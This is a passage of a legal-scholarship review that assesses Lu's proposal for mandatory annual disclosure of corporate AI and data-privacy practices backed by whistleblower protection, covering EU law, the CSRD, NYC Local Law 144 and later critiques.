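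The AI Act has since extended the protection. From 2 August 2026, its Article 87 applies the Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act. The Directive then protects an employee who reports, for example, that an employer is using AI to read workers' emotions, which the Act bans except for medical or safety reasons. But Article 87 covers only breaches of the Act, which does not require companies to publish the annual report that Lu proposes.

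Lu draws much of the whistleblower half of her proposal from Sonia Katyal, a Berkeley law professor who commented on her drafts and whose 2019 article on private accountability for AI she calls "pathbreaking". Katyal argued that employees can see what trade secrecy hides from outsiders, so the whistleblower immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act could be crucial for algorithmic accountability. Lu cites her repeatedly on access and deterrence. Lu extends the argument to EU law and adds a regular public document for employees to check. The extension to EU law matters because the American immunity covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers but not disclosures to the press.

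### Trade secrets and cost

Companies would object that the reports expose their trade secrets. Lu replies that much of what she asks for may not qualify as a trade secret. This is plausible for the number of privacy staff or complaints, but less so for the variables behind a credit score. Her two layers help with these harder cases, and later work by Cofone and Strandburg supports her. They argue that even where the risk to trade secrets is real, lawmakers can ordinarily require companies to disclose the characteristics of their training data and the main design parameters of their systems without harming innovation.

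Lu also replies that Article 5(d) of the Trade Secrets Directive suspends protection where there is a "legitimate interest" recognized by EU or national law, which may include privacy. This reads too much into the provision. Article 5(d) tells courts to dismiss a claim against someone who acquired, used or disclosed a secret to protect such an interest. It gives that person a defense but does not oblige the owner of the secret to publish anything. Article 1(2)(b) of the same directive would have supported her argument better, because it preserves any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest. Lawmakers could therefore adopt her reporting duty without amending trade secrets law.

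Reporting would cost companies money, but Lu argues that secrecy is expensive too, because companies risk fines, lawsuits and the loss of customers' trust. She cites research in which more than half of companies said that meeting customers' expectations was their most important reason for complying with the GDPR. But that research concerns their motives for complying with a different law, and she doesn't estimate what her reports would cost. If openness paid for itself, companies would also have reason to report voluntarily, but Lu wants a mandate because she expects them not to. The case for a mandate therefore has to rest on benefits to people outside the company, which Lu does not try to measure.

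Lu also expects disclosure to help innovation, because people who trust companies will share more data with them. This may be true, but more data sharing is an odd benefit to claim for a privacy proposal unless the companies deserve that trust.

### From the NFRD to the CSRD

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive was still a proposal when Lu wrote. The EU adopted it in December 2022, and it met several of her demands. The Commission expected it to raise the number of reporting companies from about 11,700 to nearly 50,000. It also required outside checks of the reports, as Lu had wanted for the AI reports she proposed.

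The detailed standards that the Commission adopted in July 2023 cover privacy explicitly. The standard on consumers and end-users lists privacy among the subjects a company must consider, and the standard on a company's own workers does the same. This improved on the NFRD's general wording about human rights. But a company reports on these subjects only if it judges them material, and none of the standards is about AI. The CSRD therefore did not adopt Lu's default rule or her indicators.

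The EU then cut the law back before most of the additional companies had reported. Nchako (2026), in *A Strategic Approach to “E”SG Reporting*, notes that the standards now cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees and an annual turnover above €450 million, and attributes the change to concern about competitiveness. Nchako says the number of companies covered fell by 80%, but that figure comes from a Commission press release of February 2025, when the cutbacks were still a proposal with a much lower turnover threshold, so the final reduction is probably larger. The Commission promoted the package as saving more than €6 billion in administrative costs, so the EU in effect accepted the cost objection that Lu answers in a paragraph.

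The largest technology companies are big enough to remain covered, and Lu aimed her proposal at large companies anyway. But headcount and revenue are poor measures of how many people an algorithm affects. SCHUFA, the credit agency in the CJEU's case on Article 22, holds data on most adults in Germany, yet its annual revenue is well below €450 million.

The EU has also postponed until 2028 the first reports from large companies that the NFRD did not already cover. The older rules have remained in use, and Google's *2025 European Union NFRD Report* (2025) still refers to the directive that Lu expected the CSRD to replace.

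Lu's 2021 proposal for the United States looks even less promising. It depended on the SEC's willingness to use securities law for social purposes. Nchako reports that the SEC stopped defending its own climate disclosure rules in court in March 2025 and proposed rescinding them in May 2026.

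## How scholars received the proposal and whether disclosure works

Most of the documented reactions to *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* predate its publication. A 2021 version won the Berkeley prize, which Lu had also won a year earlier for the article on US securities law, as Lu's curriculum vitae (2026) records. The Privacy Law Scholars Conference, where participants discuss unpublished drafts, then selected the paper for its June 2022 meeting. Andrew Selbst and Gianclaudio Malgieri commented on it there, and Lu calls their comments "incredibly helpful". The comments are not public, so readers can see their influence only in the text, most clearly in the idea of organizational opacity, which Lu credits to Selbst.

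These honors suggest that specialists thought the draft was promising, but not that they accepted its conclusions. The published Note has drawn little visible debate, with no apparent article-length reply or review. Other scholars may well cite it in footnotes, but law review footnotes often support only a general statement, such as that algorithms are opaque, without addressing the proposed remedy. Lu's curriculum vitae mentions a "Highly Recommended" notice on the Legal Theory Blog, but that was for a later article.

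A recent proposal by Song (2026), a lecturer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, closely resembles Lu's and also starts from Cambridge Analytica and securities law. Song argues that the GDPR, the California Privacy Rights Act and China's Personal Information Protection Law all try to make data processing transparent and all fail. Song therefore proposes that companies be required to tell the public what they actually did with personal data, based on reviews and audits. Song may have reached this idea independently of Lu, since anyone who takes securities law as a model is likely to arrive at regular audited reports. But Song looked at a wider set of laws and found much the same gap, which gives Lu's diagnosis some independent support.

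### Who would read the reports

Lu argues that consent fails partly because people don't read privacy notices and learn little from the ones they do read. This is a difficulty for her remedy, which gives them more to read.

The Note contains three answers to this. The reports are for shareholders, researchers, advocacy groups and regulators as well as users, and one expert who reads a report can act on behalf of many people who don't. The reports would also appear every year, after an audit, and cover what a company had done, whereas a privacy notice describes what a company may do. And employees could expose false reports.

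The first answer is the best of the three, but Lu's own footnotes weaken it. One quotes an account of a 2015 Stanford survey of institutional investors, who read company documents for a living. Most of them found proxy statements, the documents companies send out before shareholder votes, too long and difficult, and considered only a third of the information relevant. Lu uses this to argue for short reports, but it also shows that having professional readers does not solve overload.

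Readers also need some way to act on what they learn from the report. Shareholders can sell their shares or vote against the board, but they may not object to a privacy violation that makes money, and at Alphabet the founders hold a majority of the votes. Regulators can impose fines, but they can already demand information under Article 58 of the GDPR. Researchers and advocacy groups probably stand to gain the most, because they have the expertise and motive to use the information but no general power to demand it from companies. A group such as noyb could use a published figure to decide which company to complain about.

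Lu's second answer depends on her proposal to have the reports audited, but she doesn't say who should audit them or against what standard. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but auditors of Lu's reports would have no such rules for her vaguer indicators.

Lu also claims that companies behave better when they know others are watching, which would matter even if hardly anyone read the reports. She says "much research" supports this, but her footnote cites a single article from a compliance website, about the Whistleblower Directive. For the related claim that monitoring by stakeholders and employees can work better than legal obligations alone, she cites an article on deepfakes and online platforms. The idea is plausible, and Google did replace its FLoC advertising plan after outsiders criticized the published design. But the whole remedy depends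 on this effect, and Lu does not show how large it is or when it occurs.

### What a description of an algorithm leaves out

Even an honest and readable company report may not let readers predict how an algorithm will behave. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (2024), Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that an algorithm's variables and weights would be enough for this. He is writing about transparency proposals in general, many of which concentrate on these two things.

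One difficulty with disclosure is that a system can discriminate without using a forbidden variable. A hiring program that does not record gender may still use something that correlates with it. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool because it reproduced the gender bias in the company's past hiring decisions. A program may also include race explicitly to correct for bias in its training data, and a reader who saw race on the list of variables could easily and wrongly conclude that the program discriminates.

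Yoo therefore wants companies to disclose three more kinds of information:

- the source, scope and quality of the training data
- how they tested the system before releasing it
- how it has behaved since, because some problems appear only in use

Zillow, an American property company, lost heavily on a business that bought houses with the help of an algorithm. Some observers blame the pandemic, which made the housing market depart from past patterns. If they are right, even a perfect description of the algorithm would not have helped anyone foresee the losses, because the change was in the market.

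Lu's proposal meets some of this criticism. She would require companies to explain where their data comes from, how they select it and whether their systems make biased or erroneous decisions. An annual report can also cover problems that appear after release. But none of her eleven indicators measures how often a system is wrong or whether it treats one group worse than another. A bank could publish all eleven without showing whether its credit scores were fair to women. Error rates for different groups, or the share of contested decisions that the bank reversed, would be far more useful.

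Yoo also raises a constitutional problem for the American version of the proposal. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay compensation if it passes on trade secrets a company has given it. The problem is probably manageable for Lu. Monsanto won protection only for data it had submitted under an explicit promise of confidentiality, and Lu's proposal would keep source code and databases confidential between a company and the authority.

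### Rights and rules

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, gives Lu some support in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*. He argues that lawmakers rely on individual rights to do far more than they can. Many privacy problems are systemic, but rights leave each person to deal with them alone. People have neither the time nor the expertise to exercise their rights against every organization that holds their data. One person's choices also affect others, since data about one person often reveals something about their relatives or friends. These arguments favor placing a duty on companies, as Lu does in the Note, over giving individuals another right.

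But her remedy still relies partly on individual rights. One reason she gives for the reports is that people need them to detect risks before exercising those rights. To the extent that the reports work this way, Solove's objections apply to them too.

Woodrow Hartzog, Neil Richards, Ryan Durrie and Jordan Francis raise a more serious difficulty in *Against AI Half Measures* (2026). They consider transparency, bias reduction and ethical principles necessary but insufficient, because companies can adopt all three and keep a harmful business model. They want more substantive rules, including duties of loyalty to the people whose data a company holds and bans on some uses of AI.

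A company could study its users' data for signs of distress and show them gambling ads when they seem most vulnerable. If it disclosed this in its annual report, an employee would have no false statement to expose. Stopping the practice would still take public pressure or a law against it.

Lu accepts that disclosure "cannot directly fix all the problems posed by AI" and presents it as a complement to other law. This is a reasonable reply in the EU, where a regulator enforcing the GDPR could use a company's own report as evidence against it. Lu also recommends the proposal to US lawmakers, but the reply is weaker there because a company could often report truthfully on a practice that no privacy statute forbids.

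### What whistleblowers can supply

Lu's third answer to the problem of unread or misleading reports is that employees will correct them. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M, agrees in *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* (2023) that insiders are important. She argues that leaks have become the main source of crucial information about technology companies for lawmakers, regulators and the public, because the companies control almost everything else that outsiders learn. She wants broader legal protection for those who speak out.

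Bloch-Wehba calls whistleblowing an incomplete but significant source of information where systematic transparency rules are missing. She points out that whistleblowers choose what to reveal, companies choose whether and how to respond, and the law often lets companies retaliate. The public therefore learns only some of the facts, and only about firms where somebody was willing to take the risk.

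Lu would create the systematic rules and use whistleblowers to check compliance, so the two proposals fit together well. But a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that a company's report is accurate. Employees who know better may be afraid to speak, or each may know only a small part of the system. An audit can at least sample the parts that nobody has complained about.

Whistleblowers are also better at exposing lies than at correcting misleading emphasis. It is much easier for an employee to prove that a company concealed a complaint than to prove that it broke the law by mentioning the complaint in reassuring language deep in a long report. On companies' preference for good news, Lu cites a study by Rüdiger Hahn and Regina Lülfs, which examines how companies justify the bad news they do report.

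Some researchers now study how to design whistleblower programs. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, use past cases to help policymakers understand what motivates whistleblowers and how whistleblowing unfolds. They treat such programs as a way to uncover breaches of AI regulations.

### Evidence from New York and from AI developers

New York City has tried something similar to Lu's proposal on a small scale, though nobody has tried the full version. The city's Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

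Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues tested how this worked in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice.

The law covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have concluded that its software falls outside the definition, and an outsider can't tell which. Lu found the same weakness in Article 22 of the GDPR.

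The audits that did appear were nearly all favorable. In almost every comparison, the tool selected members of the less favored group at more than 80% of the rate for the most favored group, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had an obvious reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

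Enforcement did not make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising, since job applicants seldom know that software has rejected them.

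Lu's proposal would remove some of this discretion, because her default rule on materiality would require a large company to report something, and an employee could contest the report. However, her principle of minimum necessary disclosure would still let the company decide which aspects of its AI were critical and raised public concerns. New York's experience suggests that companies will interpret such terms in their own favor unless a regulator checks.

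The evidence on voluntary disclosure is better for Lu. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major AI developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models and business practices. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The fall partly reflects a harder test, because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The low average and wide spread still support Lu's view that many companies will not reveal much unless the law requires it. IBM's score also makes it hard for the others to argue that a business cannot be this open.

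The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether the information is true or whether anyone used it, so it supports a mandate without showing that one would reduce harm. Local Law 144 comes closer to testing whether a mandate reduces harm. The results so far are discouraging, but the law is a weak version of what Lu proposes, and a stricter one with active inspectors might do much better.

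### Lu's later work on harm

Lu has since changed the role of disclosure in her own account. She returned to the subject in *Regulating AI Harms* (2026), published in the same issue of the *Florida Law Review* as *Against AI Half Measures*. A September 2024 draft, titled *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, sets out the argument.

The Note starts from secrecy, but the draft starts from harm and names four primary types: eroding privacy, undermining autonomy, diminishing equality and impairing safety. Lu argues that these harms are widespread and hard to perceive, and that they accumulate. One unauthorized collection of data may reveal little about a person, for example, but a hundred may reveal a great deal once AI combines them. Two factors make the harms worse: algorithmic opacity, which stops people from detecting a harm, and a shortage of accountability mechanisms, which stops them from correcting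 it.

Calling opacity an "aggravating factor" is more accurate than the Note's account, which attributed much of the damage to opacity even where the cause lay elsewhere, as with the bias in heart disease records. Separating detection from correction also helps with cases like Google's Topics, where the public knew about the problem but had no way to fix it.

Lu's proposed remedy has also changed and now consists of three measures. Developers would assess the harm their systems may do, including harm that builds up over time. Individuals would have rights over AI systems that affect them, because assessments tend to look at groups and overlook individual differences. The third measure is disclosure duties, which the other two depend on to succeed. In the Note, Lu endorsed impact assessments only in passing and proposed no new individual rights. Whistleblower protection, which was half of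 the Note's remedy, is not among the three measures, although Lu still credits whistleblowers in the draft with revealing what Meta's algorithms did.

The draft also compares the United States, the EU and Japan, so it gives American law much more attention than the Note did. Lu concludes that all three either overlook certain harms or fail to consider how harms add up. She also presented this approach to lawmakers in a talk on harm-based legislation for AI agents at the National Conference of State Legislatures in November 2025.

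Using disclosure to support other measures partly answers Hartzog and his co-authors, since a developer would have to address the harms it finds as well as describe them. The new individual rights are harder to defend because Solove's objection applies directly to them. Lu's own account of harm strengthens that objection, since people are unlikely to exercise a right over an injury too small for them to notice.

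The draft also calls opacity "an inherent feature of AI systems". That is true of some technical opacity, but managerial invisibility, which Lu added to the Note, results from a company's own choices.
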